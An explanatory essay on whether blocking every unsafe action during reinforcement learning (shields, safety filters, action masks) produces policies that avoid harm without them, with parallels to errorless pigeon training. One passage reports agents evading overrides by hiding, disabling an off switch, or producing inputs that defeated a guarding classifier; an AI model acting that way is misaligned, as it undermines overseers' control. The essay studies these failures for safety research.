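# Does preventing every mistake during training produce AI systems that avoid harm robustly?

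## Three ways to prevent mistakes during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. When some errors would do serious harm, engineers often add a mechanism that blocks each harmful action before it takes effect. This keeps training safe, but it doesn't show whether the program has learned to avoid harm by itself or still needs the mechanism to catch its mistakes.

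A simulation in *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem on a small scale. An agent has to cross a walled square, past obstacles, to reach a goal. In some training runs, a filter checks every movement the agent proposes and alters any that would take it too fast towards a wall or an obstacle. If the filter works as designed, the agent never hits anything during training. The researchers then switch the filter off and put the agent into squares with new layouts. They can't tell from a collision-free training record whether the agent will steer around the walls or drive into them.

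### Learning from trial and error

Researchers call the learning program the agent. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, such as its own position and the positions of nearby obstacles, and chooses an action, such as a speed and a direction. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designers chose to measure how well the task is going. Yang and colleagues gave one point for reaching the goal, took one off for hitting a wall or an obstacle, and gave extra reward for progress along the way. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy over many thousands of steps so that actions that led to a high total reward become more likely.

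A new policy is close to random, so the agent makes many mistakes early in training. These mistakes are harmless in a video game but can be serious when the agent controls a car or a power grid. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out that an agent with no prior knowledge of its surroundings will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and suffered the result. A heavy penalty cannot prevent the first catastrophe, because the agent learns from the penalty only after incurring it. Saunders and colleagues would accept a self-driving car that is slow to learn, but it must not hit a pedestrian even on its first day.

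Simulation is a partial solution, since a simulated crash hurts no one. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately, and that safety matters most in tasks that involve people. Engineers also have a more practical reason to prevent violations during training. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) note in *Safety Filtering While Training* that a mechanism that eliminates them makes it possible to train directly on a physical robot.

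Researchers now apply the same requirement to language models. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers models that developers tune using human judgements of their answers. It requires every version of the model that runs during training, including versions used only to explore, to stay within all the limits on harmful output.

### How a shield works

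Here, a violation is an executed action or a reached state that breaks the safety rule. A shield is any mechanism outside the learner that stops unsafe actions from being executed. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced the standard way to build one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They took the idea from formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving that systems behave correctly.

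Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at between 0 and 1 litre per second, and flows in at between 1 and 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the designers do not know. The agent must find a pattern of opening and closing the valve that saves energy. During the search, the tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

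The designers first write these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always, or never, happen over time. They then add a rough model of the environment, which for the tank covers only how far the water level can move in one second with the valve open or shut. The model can leave out the heater, but it must include every change in the water level that could occur. The designers then construct a game from the rules and the model. One player sets the valve, and an imaginary opponent picks the inflow and outflow in the most damaging way the model permits. The tank's game has 602 states.

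An algorithm then works backwards from failure. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by shielding researchers, describes the procedure, it first marks every state that breaks a rule. Next it marks every state from which the opponent can force a move into a marked state, whatever the agent does, and it repeats this step until there is nothing left to mark. Call the set of unmarked states W. The shield's whole behaviour then follows from one definition:

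allowed(s) = { a : every state that could follow action a in state s lies in W }

In the tank, the shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could enter and none might leave, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a valve that closed at 3 litres would have to stay closed for three seconds, and the tank could drain completely in that time.

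The shield steps in when the tank is at 94 litres, before anything is wrong, because it plans ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which the shield has to brake long before the edge. This keeps the car safe, but it also means the car never gets near the edge at speed. A situation like that, one or a few steps from a violation, is a near-violation state, and a shielded learner seldom or never visits one.

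A shield of this kind forbids an action only if, according to the model, that action could lead to a violation that the agent can no longer prevent. Its guarantee depends on the model, so it does not protect against a state that the model wrongly treats as harmless. Assuming a worst-case opponent can also be too strict for a world in which sensors sometimes fail and the wind sometimes gusts. Designers may then use a probabilistic shield, which permits an action if the agent can still act so that the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps stays below a chosen threshold.

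A shield can act at either of two points. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses and gives it a list of options with the unsafe ones removed. Programmers usually implement the list as an action mask, which marks the unsafe options as unavailable. This design is still in use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, presents software that computes a shield once, before training, and applies it as a mask at every step.

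A post-posed shield acts after the agent has chosen. It lets safe choices through and replaces unsafe ones, so the proposed action and the executed action can differ. In robotics, where an action is a velocity or a force and not an item on a list, the usual form is a safety filter, which substitutes a safe action close to the proposed one. The filter of Yang and colleagues solves this problem at each step:

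minimise ‖v − v_proposed‖² subject to ∇h(q) · v ≥ −α h(q)

Here q is the agent's position, v is its velocity, h(q) is the clearance to the nearest wall or obstacle, and ∇h(q) points directly away from that obstacle. The constraint makes the agent approach more slowly the closer it is. If α is 2 per second and the clearance is half a metre, the agent may approach at no more than one metre per second, so the filter reduces a proposed approach speed of three metres per second to one. The filter does not change any sideways motion.

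A shield can be based on a person's judgment of what is unacceptable instead of a proof. In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, a person watched an agent play Atari games, blocked moves that looked catastrophic and replaced them with safe ones. A classifier trained on the person's decisions later replaced the person.

### Arranging, blocking and leaving out

Shields are only one way to keep a learner from making mistakes, and the evidence on the subject mixes three quite different practices.

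A trainer can arrange the task so that the learner never attempts the wrong act. Psychologists have trained pigeons this way by making the wrong signal so faint and brief at first that the birds do not respond to it. The birds are free to err, so they practise making the correct choice themselves, but they never experience what follows from the wrong one.

Blocking is different, because the learner does choose the wrong act and something else prevents it. What the learner can gather from the episode depends on what the designers write into its training record. Take a tank at 95 litres, where the agent proposes to open the valve and the shield keeps it shut. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods with hard guarantees, list four possibilities, which for the tank come to this:

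- The record pairs "open" with the reward that followed from staying shut. On this evidence, opening the valve at 95 litres is perfectly fine.
- The record pairs "open" with the same reward minus a penalty, which tells the agent that the proposal was bad, though not what would have happened.
- The record contains only "shut" and its reward. The agent's attempt to open the valve has disappeared.
- The record holds both the penalised proposal and the executed action.

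When a shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the way training records the unsafe proposal determines whether the learner receives any sign that it was about to do harm. One option is to credit the proposal with the safe action's reward. Alshiekh and colleagues write that in this case "the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", because the shield always replaces them. They also consider punishing the proposal, but find no guarantee that the final policy will then exclude unsafe actions. In both cases, they conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

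The third practice is to keep examples of the wrong act out of the training data. It suits systems that learn by copying, such as a driving program that imitates recordings of careful drivers or a language model whose developers have removed harmful passages from its training text. The learner cannot make mistakes while it studies the examples, and no shield corrects it. It also cannot tell a forbidden act from one that is merely rare. Saunders and colleagues expect a policy copied from safe human demonstrations to be much safer at the outset than a random one. But they warn that any deviation from the demonstrator can result in an unsafe action. Recordings in which nothing goes wrong also contain few examples of how to recover.

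Action masks don't fit neatly into this division. Mechanically, a mask is a shield, since it sits outside the learner and makes certain acts impossible. But the information available to the learner is more like what it gets when examples are left out, because the agent never proposes the forbidden act and the act never appears in the record.

These differences limit how far a finding about one practice applies to another. A pigeon that never pecked at the wrong signal and a robot whose filter caught ten thousand collisions can both have training records with no mistakes. But the pigeon has practised holding back, while the robot may have practised proposing actions that would cause collisions.

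### Telling avoidance from dependence

A policy has internalised avoidance if the policy itself proposes safe actions, so that violations stay rare when the shield is off. It is dependent on the shield if it is safe with the shield and much less safe without it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that an agent "may grow dependent on the safety filter" and perform poorly once the filter is removed. They do not consider this a problem for their own drones, which keep the filter.

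Others have reasons to remove the filter. Yang and colleagues want to do without a filter that solves an optimisation problem at every control step, because it uses computing power that a humanoid robot can hardly spare and works badly with noisy estimates of the robot's position. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) add in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a shield may be more cautious than the task requires, and that a policy is easier to verify formally when it runs without one.

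The basic measurement is the unshielded test, which runs the trained policy with the shield switched off and counts the violations. Researchers who study human movement use a similar design when they train people with guidance and test them later without it. *It Pays to Go Off-Track* summarises their guidance hypothesis, which predicts that too much guidance improves performance during practice but worsens it on the later test. *Acoustic spectral feedback in vocal learning*, a review of research on singing and speech, gives the proposed mechanism, which is that learners tend to rely on the feedback signal instead of building an internal model of the skill.

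A low violation count in an unshielded test means little unless the agent also completes its task, since an agent that stands still will never hit a wall. If reward falls without the shield but violations stay rare, the agent does not depend on the shield in the sense used here. Comparing one policy with its shield on and off shows whether that policy depends on the shield. To find out whether the shield made the policy worse, researchers must also train a policy without a shield and test it in the same way.

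Leaving the shield on and counting how often it intervenes avoids the danger of testing the agent without it. Saunders and colleagues used such a count to estimate how many catastrophes their agent would have caused without blocking. The estimate could well be too low, because the shield corrects each bad proposal and the agent carries on from a familiar state. Without the shield, a single mistake can leave the agent in an unfamiliar state, where its next choice may be worse.

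Switching the shield off in familiar surroundings is also a fairly easy test. A policy may avoid every wall simply because the route it learned does not pass near one. New situations expose this, so Yang and colleagues compared their policies over 1,000 layouts with the start, goal and obstacles placed at random. Disturbances test what the agent does after being pushed off its intended path and into a near-violation state that the shield used to keep it out of. To create them, the researchers added random noise to the agent's velocity, scaled to a fifth of its top speed. A policy could pass with the shield off in a familiar room and still fail in a new one, or fail only when disturbed, so a single unshielded test cannot establish that avoidance is robust.

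## What a protected learner can and cannot learn from its data

The water tank shows the simplest reason to expect dependence on the shield. Once the valve is shut, the shield blocks it from opening at any level above 93 litres. Suppose two policies differ only at those levels, where one tries to open the valve and the other leaves it shut. The shield keeps the valve shut in both cases, so the tank passes through the same levels, the heater uses the same energy, and the two policies collect the same reward.

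This holds for any shield. Write F(s, a) for the action that the shield executes when the agent proposes a in state s. Two policies π and π′ earn the same expected reward if, in every state s that they reach,

F(s, π(s)) = F(s, π′(s))

Training ranks policies by the reward they collect, so it does not favour the safe policy over others that collect the same reward. The shield blocks the valve from opening at six whole-litre levels, 94 to 99, and the agent can propose "open" or "shut" at each. This gives 2⁶ = 64 policies that are indistinguishable behind the shield, only one of which proposes "shut" at all six levels. Which of the 64 the agent learns depends on its starting weights, chance, and what it carries over from levels where it was free to choose.

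This was not a problem for Alshiekh and colleagues, who keep their shield on after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a safety filter does not reduce long-run performance if the same filter stays on, but it also cites reports that a policy unaware of its filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions.

### When reward does tell proposals apart

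The argument covers only proposals that lead to the same executed action. Often the shield's substitute is worse than what the agent could have done by itself. For example, a robot loses time when a filter stops it in front of a wall, so a policy that steers around the wall earns more reward. Training then favours policies that trigger the filter less. This incentive is weakest when the shield's substitutes are excellent.

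An agent can also recover the lost reward by getting around the shield. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes two ways to do this. The agent can move to states where the overseer has less control, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch, or it can choose harmful actions that the constraint fails to block. The paper cites the Atari agent of Saunders and colleagues, which learned to produce inputs that defeated the classifier guarding it.

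Langlois and Everitt's main finding is that the effect of overrides on the learned policy depends on the learning algorithm. Some algorithms, such as evolution strategies, evaluate a policy only by its total reward, so they settle on whatever policy does best with the overrides in place. Q-learning instead estimates, for each action in each state, the total reward that would follow if the agent executed that action and then always took the best action available. Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy satisfying Q-learning's equations is optimal for the environment *without* overrides, even though the agent trained with them.

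A Q-learner should end up acting as if no shield existed, which is safe only if violations reduce the reward, and a shielded learner never experiences that reduction. Q-learning also needs to execute every action many times in every state before its estimates become reliable. An agent can still do this if an overseer interrupts it only occasionally. If a shield blocks an action every time, the estimate for that action stays at its starting value or depends entirely on the network's generalization from other states.

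### Why a masked action keeps its score

An action mask prevents the agent from proposing a forbidden action. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) analyzes how this affects learning.

A policy network that chooses from a list gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits l into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

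Policy gradient methods sample an action, observe the total reward G that follows, and change the logits in proportion to G times the gradient of log p, where p is the chosen action's probability. That gradient is 1 − p for the chosen action's logit and, for each other logit, the negative of that action's probability. If G is positive, the chosen action becomes more likely and the rest become less likely.

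In Huang and Ontañón's example there are four actions, all four logits are 1, and the reward is 1 whatever the agent does. Each action has a probability of 0.25. If the agent picks the first, the gradient is

(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

Now let the third action be forbidden. The mask replaces its logit with a huge negative number, such as minus 100 million, before the softmax step. The third probability drops to practically zero and the other three rise to a third each. If the agent again picks the first action, the gradient is

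(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

The zero appears because the mask discards the third logit and puts a constant in its place. Changing that logit has no effect on what the agent does, so training does not adjust it. Huang and Ontañón prove that the result is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy, so training is working as intended, which is to improve the agent with its mask on.

Suppose training continues until the logits are (3, 0, 1, 0). The first action has won, and the third still has the score it started with. Behind the mask, the agent picks the first action about 91% of the time and never picks the third. With the mask off, the probability of the third action is

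e¹ / (e³ + e⁰ + e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 24.80 ≈ 0.11

With an 11% chance at each step, the agent has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.89²⁰) of taking the forbidden action at least once over twenty such steps.

The risk is smaller if training has widened the gap between the agent's top-scoring action and the rest. With logits of (5, −1, 1, −1), the agent has a 1.8% chance of choosing the third action at each step and about a 30% chance of choosing it at least once in twenty steps. But the agent has learned nothing more about the third action, which is less likely only because the top score is now further above its own. Where no permitted action is clearly best, the scores stay close together and the forbidden action remains likely. An agent that always takes its highest-scoring action would avoid the third action in both examples, but only because that action's starting score happened to be lower than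 the top action's score.

One variant does change the masked action's logit. The agent samples from the masked probabilities, but the programmer computes the gradient from the unmasked ones, which again gives (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking and found that it made the policy change far more abruptly between updates. It is also a poor way to teach avoidance, because the change in the third action's logit doesn't depend on whether that action is harmful. The logit falls here because the first action earned a positive reward, and it would have risen if that reward had been negative.

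The arithmetic above assumes that each state has its own logits. A real network computes the logits for every state from the same weights, so training in one state changes the logits in others, including those of masked actions. This can help, because an action that proves useless wherever the mask permits it will probably also have a low logit where the mask forbids it. This may partly explain why Huang and Ontañón's agents still did some useful work after the researchers removed the mask.

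Sharing can also do harm. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the survival game Craftax. One of the game's 43 actions, descending to the next floor, works only on a staircase, and the mask forbids it everywhere else. Masked agents learned that descending is valuable on staircases, and they then gave it a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in places where it was forbidden. That is more than ten times the probability an untrained network would give it, which is 1 in 43, or about 0.023.

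The researchers also compared the network's internal activity in states where an action was allowed with its activity in states where it was forbidden. Under masking, the two stayed highly correlated, at about 0.8 or above. When the network also had to predict which actions were allowed, the correlation fell to about 0.4. This fits the idea that masked training does not push a network to learn where the boundary lies. In Craftax the mistake is harmless, because trying to descend without a staircase does nothing. The mistake would matter more for an action such as overtaking, which is useful on an open road and forbidden before a blind bend.

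### Many unsafe proposals, one safe action

A safety filter gives the learner slightly more information than a mask does, because the agent proposes the unsafe action and receives a reward for it. But it receives the same reward for many different proposals. The filter described earlier limits a robot half a metre from a wall to an approach speed of one metre per second. It reduces proposals of 1.5, 3 and 10 metres per second to 1, so the robot ends up in the same place each time.

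Action projection replaces an unsafe proposal with the closest safe action, which lies on the edge of the safe set. Every unsafe proposal on a line running outwards from a point on that edge, at right angles to it, maps back to the same point. The agent's experience therefore carries no information about how far outside the safe set a proposal was. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

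This is a particular problem for actor-critic methods, which train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the total reward to expect from an action. Training shifts the actor's proposals in whichever direction raises that estimate. An accurate critic gives 1.5, 3 and 10 metres per second the same estimate because they lead to equal results. The estimate is flat between those values, so an actor that proposes 3 has no slope to follow back towards 1. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

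A simulated drone that has to balance illustrates this. The actor receives 50 updates, starting from one fixed state. Without a filter, its proposals move to the best action, which in this task is also safe, but with a filter they never enter the safe set.

Random exploration can turn this indifference into a preference for unsafe proposals. Suppose the robot gets more reward the faster it moves towards a goal near the wall, and its proposed speeds vary around an average with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second. If the average is exactly the permitted maximum of 1, the filter cuts the faster half of the proposals to 1 and leaves the slower half unchanged, so the executed speed averages 0.92. If the average is 1.4, the filter cuts nearly all of the proposals to 1, and the executed speed averages 0.998. The robot therefore gets more reward by proposing speeds well above the limit.

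Markgraf and colleagues compare two places to put the filter in the learning calculation. In the first design, the filter is part of the environment. The learner proposes an action and observes the result, and the critic has to learn the filter's effect from this data. In the second, the filter is part of the policy. The critic scores only executed actions, and the training software uses calculus to find how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one.

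Making the filter part of the policy gives the learner exact information about what the filter does, but the learner still gets no gradient when the filter caps its speed. When the filter cuts 3 metres per second to 1, it also cuts 2.9 to 1, so the derivative of the executed speed with respect to the proposed speed is zero. The zero gradient now comes from the filter instead of the critic.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is in the policy or in the environment. For one common family of algorithms, in which the policy is random and the critic scores states instead of actions, the two designs also produce identical updates at every step. They differ when the policy is deterministic. The zero derivative is exact when the filter is in the policy, but when it is in the environment, the critic is a learned approximation whose errors can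 give the actor a nonzero derivative to learn from. In experiments on four simulated tasks, deterministic agents with the filter in the policy did clearly worse on three, and some training runs failed to converge.

Those experiments measured reward in a framework that keeps the filter on after training, so they show that aliasing hampers learning but don't show how often the agents would have crashed without the filter. The usual remedy is to penalize the agent for the distance between its proposed and executed actions, which restores a gradient towards the safe set.

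### States the learner never visits

Another remedy for aliasing is to learn only from executed actions and ignore the proposals. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) tested this remedy by training three simulated robots to cross an arena past one another and four obstacles, with a filter preventing every collision. One version used soft actor-critic, which learns from proposals, and another used implicit Q-learning, set up to learn only from the executed actions.

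With the filter removed, at least one collision occurred in 98.3% of episodes with soft actor-critic and in 8.0% with implicit Q-learning. Nearly all the robots reached their goals with both algorithms. The algorithms also differ in other ways, but a gap this large is what we would expect from aliasing.

The researchers then ran the same policies, without retraining, in an arena with sixteen robots, and both versions had a collision in every episode. Some increase was inevitable, since sixteen robots form 120 pairs that could collide and three robots form only three. But Gadipudi and colleagues attributed the failure to missing data, because training had never included a crowd about to collide. When they gave the implicit Q-learning version extra training on artificial near-collision states, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 100% to 7%. Learning from executed actions had corrected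 what the robots learned in familiar states, but it could not add the states that the filter had kept out of the data.

Near-violation states can be missing from the training record even when a heavy robot has often been close to a wall. The filter described earlier allows an approach speed of twice the clearance per second, so a robot ten centimetres from a wall may approach at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The record may contain thousands of moments at that distance, all of them slow. It contains none in which the robot is ten centimetres away and closing at two metres per second. The network has seen that distance and that speed separately but never together, so it has to extrapolate.

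In 2010, Ross and Bagnell bounded how quickly mistakes can multiply in unfamiliar states like this one when a system learns by copying an expert. Suppose the system makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured in the states the expert visits, and a run lasts T steps. If the system returned to familiar states after every mistake, it would make about εT mistakes per run. But a single mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited, and it may then make a mistake at every remaining step, so the bound on the expected number of mistakes is εT².

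With a mistake rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, the first figure is 0.1 mistakes per run and the second is 10. Doubling the run length doubles the first and quadruples the second. For a shielded learner, the policy and shield together take the place of the expert, so an estimate based on blocked proposals, like that of Saunders and colleagues, could be far too low.

The bound is a worst case, and in many physical tasks mistakes don't build up like this. A car that drifts slightly out of its lane can steer back. Gadipudi and colleagues prove a result of this kind for robots that set their own velocity directly. If the policy exceeds the filter's speed limit by no more than a fixed amount in every state it reaches, the robot can overstep its safety margin by at most that amount divided by α, however long it runs. For example, if α is 2 per second and the excess is never more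 than 0.1 metres per second, the overstep is at most five centimetres.

The condition is demanding, though, because "every state it reaches" includes the near-collision states that filtered training leaves out. A policy could meet the condition throughout its training data and still violate it once the filter is off.

### What unprotected learners get wrong

These arguments count against shielded training only if learning from mistakes works better, and that approach has its own problems, including forgetting. Lipton and colleagues described forgetting in 2016 in agents that train on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. Early in training, the buffer is full of catastrophes. As the agent improves, new catastrophes become rare and old ones drop out of the buffer. The network then loses what it had learned about them, and the agent starts causing them again. Lipton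 and colleagues proposed a method called intrinsic fear, in which a second network learns to recognise approaching danger and lowers the agent's reward when it does.

As an agent learns to avoid violations, it collects fewer examples of them. If one step in a hundred is a violation, a buffer of 100,000 steps holds about 1,000 examples. Once the agent has cut its rate to one in 10,000, the buffer holds about ten. An unshielded agent that has learned to behave well may therefore be training on much the same data as a shielded one. If the unshielded agent starts to forget, it will commit new violations and can learn from them, but nothing prevents the harm they do. A shielded agent that forgets commits no violations, so the forgetting can't be detected from its violation record.

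*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid robot with 29 joints to keep clear of a person, even when something pushes the robot. It keeps a large store of earlier unsafe and near-violation experience so that the system does not forget it as the robot's behaviour improves. But this experience trains only the safety components: a critic that predicts the worst harm to come, a backup policy and the filter. The policy that performs the task learns from filtered runs, using only the task reward. The system's knowledge of danger therefore stays in the safety components, and the task policy cannot use it if someone removes them.

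Unprotected learners can also learn to avoid too much. Zabounidis and colleagues call this valid action suppression, and it arises from the same shared weights that made masked agents overrate descending. Early in training, a Craftax agent without a mask hasn't yet found a staircase, so trying to descend achieves nothing and training lowers that action's score. Because the weights are shared, the score also drops for staircases the agent has never seen. By the time it reaches one, it hardly ever tries to descend.

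The researchers prove a limit on how likely the action can still be when the agent first reaches a state s* where it would work:

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

Here n is the number of actions, and K is the total downward push that training in other states has given the action's logit in s*. With 43 actions and a K of 5, the probability is at most 0.00016. The proof assumes that the logits are linear in fixed features, which isn't true of a network that is still learning its features, but the experiments show the same pattern. In Craftax, the probability of descending where it was allowed fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. In masked agents, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

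This can happen without punishment. An invalid action in Craftax has no effect and does not reduce reward, but it loses probability because other actions do better. The effect should be stronger in an agent that is penalised for each violation. A driving agent penalised for swerving on ordinary roads might stop trying to swerve long before it meets an obstacle that requires it. A mask prevents this, and also prevents the agent from learning avoidance, because training does not directly raise or lower the forbidden action's score in the states where it is forbidden.

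The unmasked agents eventually visited enough staircases to relearn the suppressed action, though its probability stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With the strongest of the three network designs, they finished with an average score of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for agents trained and tested with a mask.

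## Pigeons trained without errors

In 1946 the psychologists Lashley and Wade argued that an animal rewarded for responding to one signal will not hold back from other signals until it has tried them and found that they bring no reward. On that view, an animal must make mistakes to learn which signals to ignore. Herbert Terrace published a counterexample in 1963, in which pigeons learned to ignore an unrewarded signal with hardly any mistaken responses along the way. Over the next decade or so, he and others disturbed such birds in several ways to test how robust the learning was.

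### How Terrace trained the birds

The pigeon stands in a small chamber facing a key, a disc that lights up in different colours and registers each peck. Pecking the key produces grain when it is red and nothing when it is green. The key alternates between the two colours, so the bird has to peck during red and wait during green. Psychologists call the rewarded signal S+ and the unrewarded one S−, and they count every peck at S− as an error.

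Terrace varied when and how he introduced the green key. Some birds first saw it soon after they had learned to peck red, and others only after many sessions with red alone. For some birds green appeared abruptly, at full brightness and for its full duration, while for others Terrace faded it in. *Errorless learning in newborn chicks* (Robinson, Foster and Bridges, 1976) reports that he began the fading with a dark key shown for five seconds, then increased its brightness and duration until it was a fully lit green key shown for three minutes at a time.

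Combining the two choices gave four small groups. Birds pecked green fewer than ten times each when it was introduced early and gradually, and thousands of times when it was introduced late and abruptly. The other two groups fell in between, so starting early and starting gradually both helped, but neither alone kept errors as low as the two together. Later researchers usually called a bird errorless if it made 40 or fewer pecks at S−, so the term means very few errors, not necessarily none.

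Fading evidently works without a long history of trial and error. Adult pigeons have made plenty of mistakes before they reach a laboratory, so Robinson and colleagues tested nine newly hatched chicks. For six, the researchers raised the brightness of the green key in about 32 small steps over some 160 rewards. The other three saw it at full brightness from the start. All six chicks trained with fading stayed under the 40-peck limit and then went five sessions in a row without pecking green. The other three made more than five times as many errors, and none looked likely to manage five sessions without one.

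### Why the birds hardly ever tried

A bird that has only just learned to peck a red key is unlikely to peck a dark one, and at first it has only five seconds to do so. None of the nine chicks pecked the dark key while learning to peck the red one. Each later step changes the key so slightly that the bird's situation is almost the same as the one in which it just held back. Starting early helps because the habit of pecking the key is still weak. After weeks of rewarded pecking, a bird is likely to peck the key whatever appears on it.

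The green key worked throughout, so only the bird's own restraint kept it from pecking.

The method doesn't always work. Karpicke and Hearst (1975), in *Inhibitory Control and Errorless Discrimination Learning*, followed Terrace's procedure closely, using unpublished details he supplied. According to Robinson and colleagues, only 9 of their 61 pigeons learned the colours without errors. Haude reported in 1973 that the procedure had failed with monkeys.

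A success rate that low makes the later comparisons harder to interpret. Experimenters can choose which birds are trained with fading, but not which of those birds learn without errors. If only one bird in seven does, the errorless group may consist of unusually cautious or attentive birds, and some of their later behavior may come from temperament rather than training.

A recent study of pet dogs has a similar weakness. Handley, Hazel and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing trial-and-error to errorless learning procedures in training pet dogs*, adapted Terrace's method to blue and yellow discs, because dogs see red and green poorly. Compared with dogs trained by trial and error, dogs trained by fading were more likely to master the task, learned faster, and showed fewer signs of frustration. But only 8 of the 24 dogs recruited reached the final stage, four in each group. The statistical analysis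 also counted each session as a separate observation, which makes four dogs look like a much larger sample. The result suggests that fading can work outside the pigeon chamber, but it is weak evidence of how large the benefit is.

### Drugs, extinction and reversal

Terrace first tested robustness with drugs. In another study from 1963, he gave trained pigeons chlorpromazine, a tranquilliser, and imipramine, an antidepressant. Damron (1974), in *An Experimental Study of By-products of Successive Discrimination Learning in the Pigeon*, a thesis that reviews Terrace's work, reports that birds that had learned with errors started pecking S− again while drugged, whereas birds that had learned without errors carried on as before.

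Terrace proposed that unrewarded pecking had made S− unpleasant to the first group, which kept them from pecking it until the drug dulled the unpleasantness. A simpler explanation also fits. A bird that has pecked green thousands of times has a habit of pecking it and something that suppresses the habit, so when a drug weakens the suppression, the pecking returns. The errorless bird never formed the habit. On either explanation, the drug disrupted avoidance learned with errors but not avoidance learned without them.

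The birds' discrimination between colours did not hold up under every disturbance. Terrace (1969), in *Extinction of a discriminative operant following discrimination learning with and without errors*, tested it under extinction, in which rewards stop altogether. He trained pigeons to peck red and leave green alone in one of two arrangements. In the first, the birds could peck freely, and pecks at red brought grain only now and then. In the second, the key lit up for separate trials, and every response to red brought grain. He then withheld all grain while the two colours continued to alternate.

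When the rewards stopped, errorless birds from the first arrangement still left green alone, but those from the second pecked it persistently, though they had hardly touched it before. Because the arrangements differed in two ways, Terrace ran a second experiment with separate trials but only occasional rewards. These birds also left green alone when the rewards stopped, so the occasional rewards had protected the birds in the first arrangement.

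A likely reason is that the birds rewarded only occasionally had already pecked at red many times without getting grain, so a stretch without it was familiar. The birds rewarded for every peck at red had almost no experience of a peck that failed, at either colour, and for them extinction was a drastic change. If so, avoidance broke down in the birds with the most nearly perfect history. They had also held back from green only while pecking red brought grain, and once it stopped doing so, trying green was not foolish.

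Reversal is a different disturbance, in which pecks at the old S− are now rewarded and pecks at the old S+ are not. Marsh and Johnson (1968), in *Discrimination reversal following learning without “errors”*, reversed the signals for pigeons trained by Terrace's method. The birds gave up the old S+ about as readily as a control group that had been rewarded for every peck. But most did not peck the old S− during five days of reversal training, so they never learned the new rule.

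A second experiment, *Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning*, found a weaker effect. For three pigeons, S− appeared late and abruptly, and all three learned with errors. For three others, it appeared early and gradually, and two learned without errors. After the reversal, the two groups began pecking the newly rewarded colour at essentially the same rate, except for one gradually trained bird that needed substantially more exposure. The abstract's conclusion that errorless training slows reversal rests mostly on that bird.

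Marsh and Johnson's birds show how avoidance can prevent its own correction. A bird that occasionally pecks green will soon discover that pecking it is now rewarded, but a bird that never pecks it won't, however long the new rule lasts. This is an advantage if the forbidden act is still harmful and a drawback if circumstances have changed. It also means we can't tell from five days without a peck whether the birds disliked green or simply had no tendency to peck it.

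### Does the bird avoid S− or ignore it?

Terrace believed that pigeons trained without errors ignored the unrewarded stimulus (S−). In his theory, S− becomes unpleasant when a bird pecks it and gets nothing, so it stays neutral for a bird that never pecks it. As evidence, he cited several side effects of ordinary training that he did not find after errorless training.

Birds that had learned with errors often showed emotional behaviour, such as flapping their wings or turning away from the key when S− appeared. They also showed behavioural contrast, pecking S+ faster than before once pecking S− was no longer rewarded. A third effect, peak shift, appeared when experimenters tested the birds on colours they had not met in training. The birds often pecked most at a colour slightly beyond S+, on the side away from S−, rather than at S+ itself.

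The usual explanation of peak shift treats the bird's response as an attraction to S+ minus an aversion to S−, with both spreading to similar colours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attraction alone would produce 100 pecks a minute at S+ and 80 at the colour on either side, one of which is S−. Aversion removes 60 of those pecks at S−, 40 at S+ and 10 at the colour on the far side of S+. The bird then pecks S− 20 times a minute, S+ 60 times and the far colour 70 times. If S− were neutral, the peak would stay at S+.

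Grusec tested this account in 1968, in an experiment that Damron describes. Pigeons that had learned with errors showed a large peak shift, and errorless pigeons showed a negligible one. Grusec then gave half of each group electric shocks while S− was on, whatever the birds were doing. The shocked errorless birds now showed a substantial shift, so S− had apparently not been unpleasant enough to produce one before the shocks.

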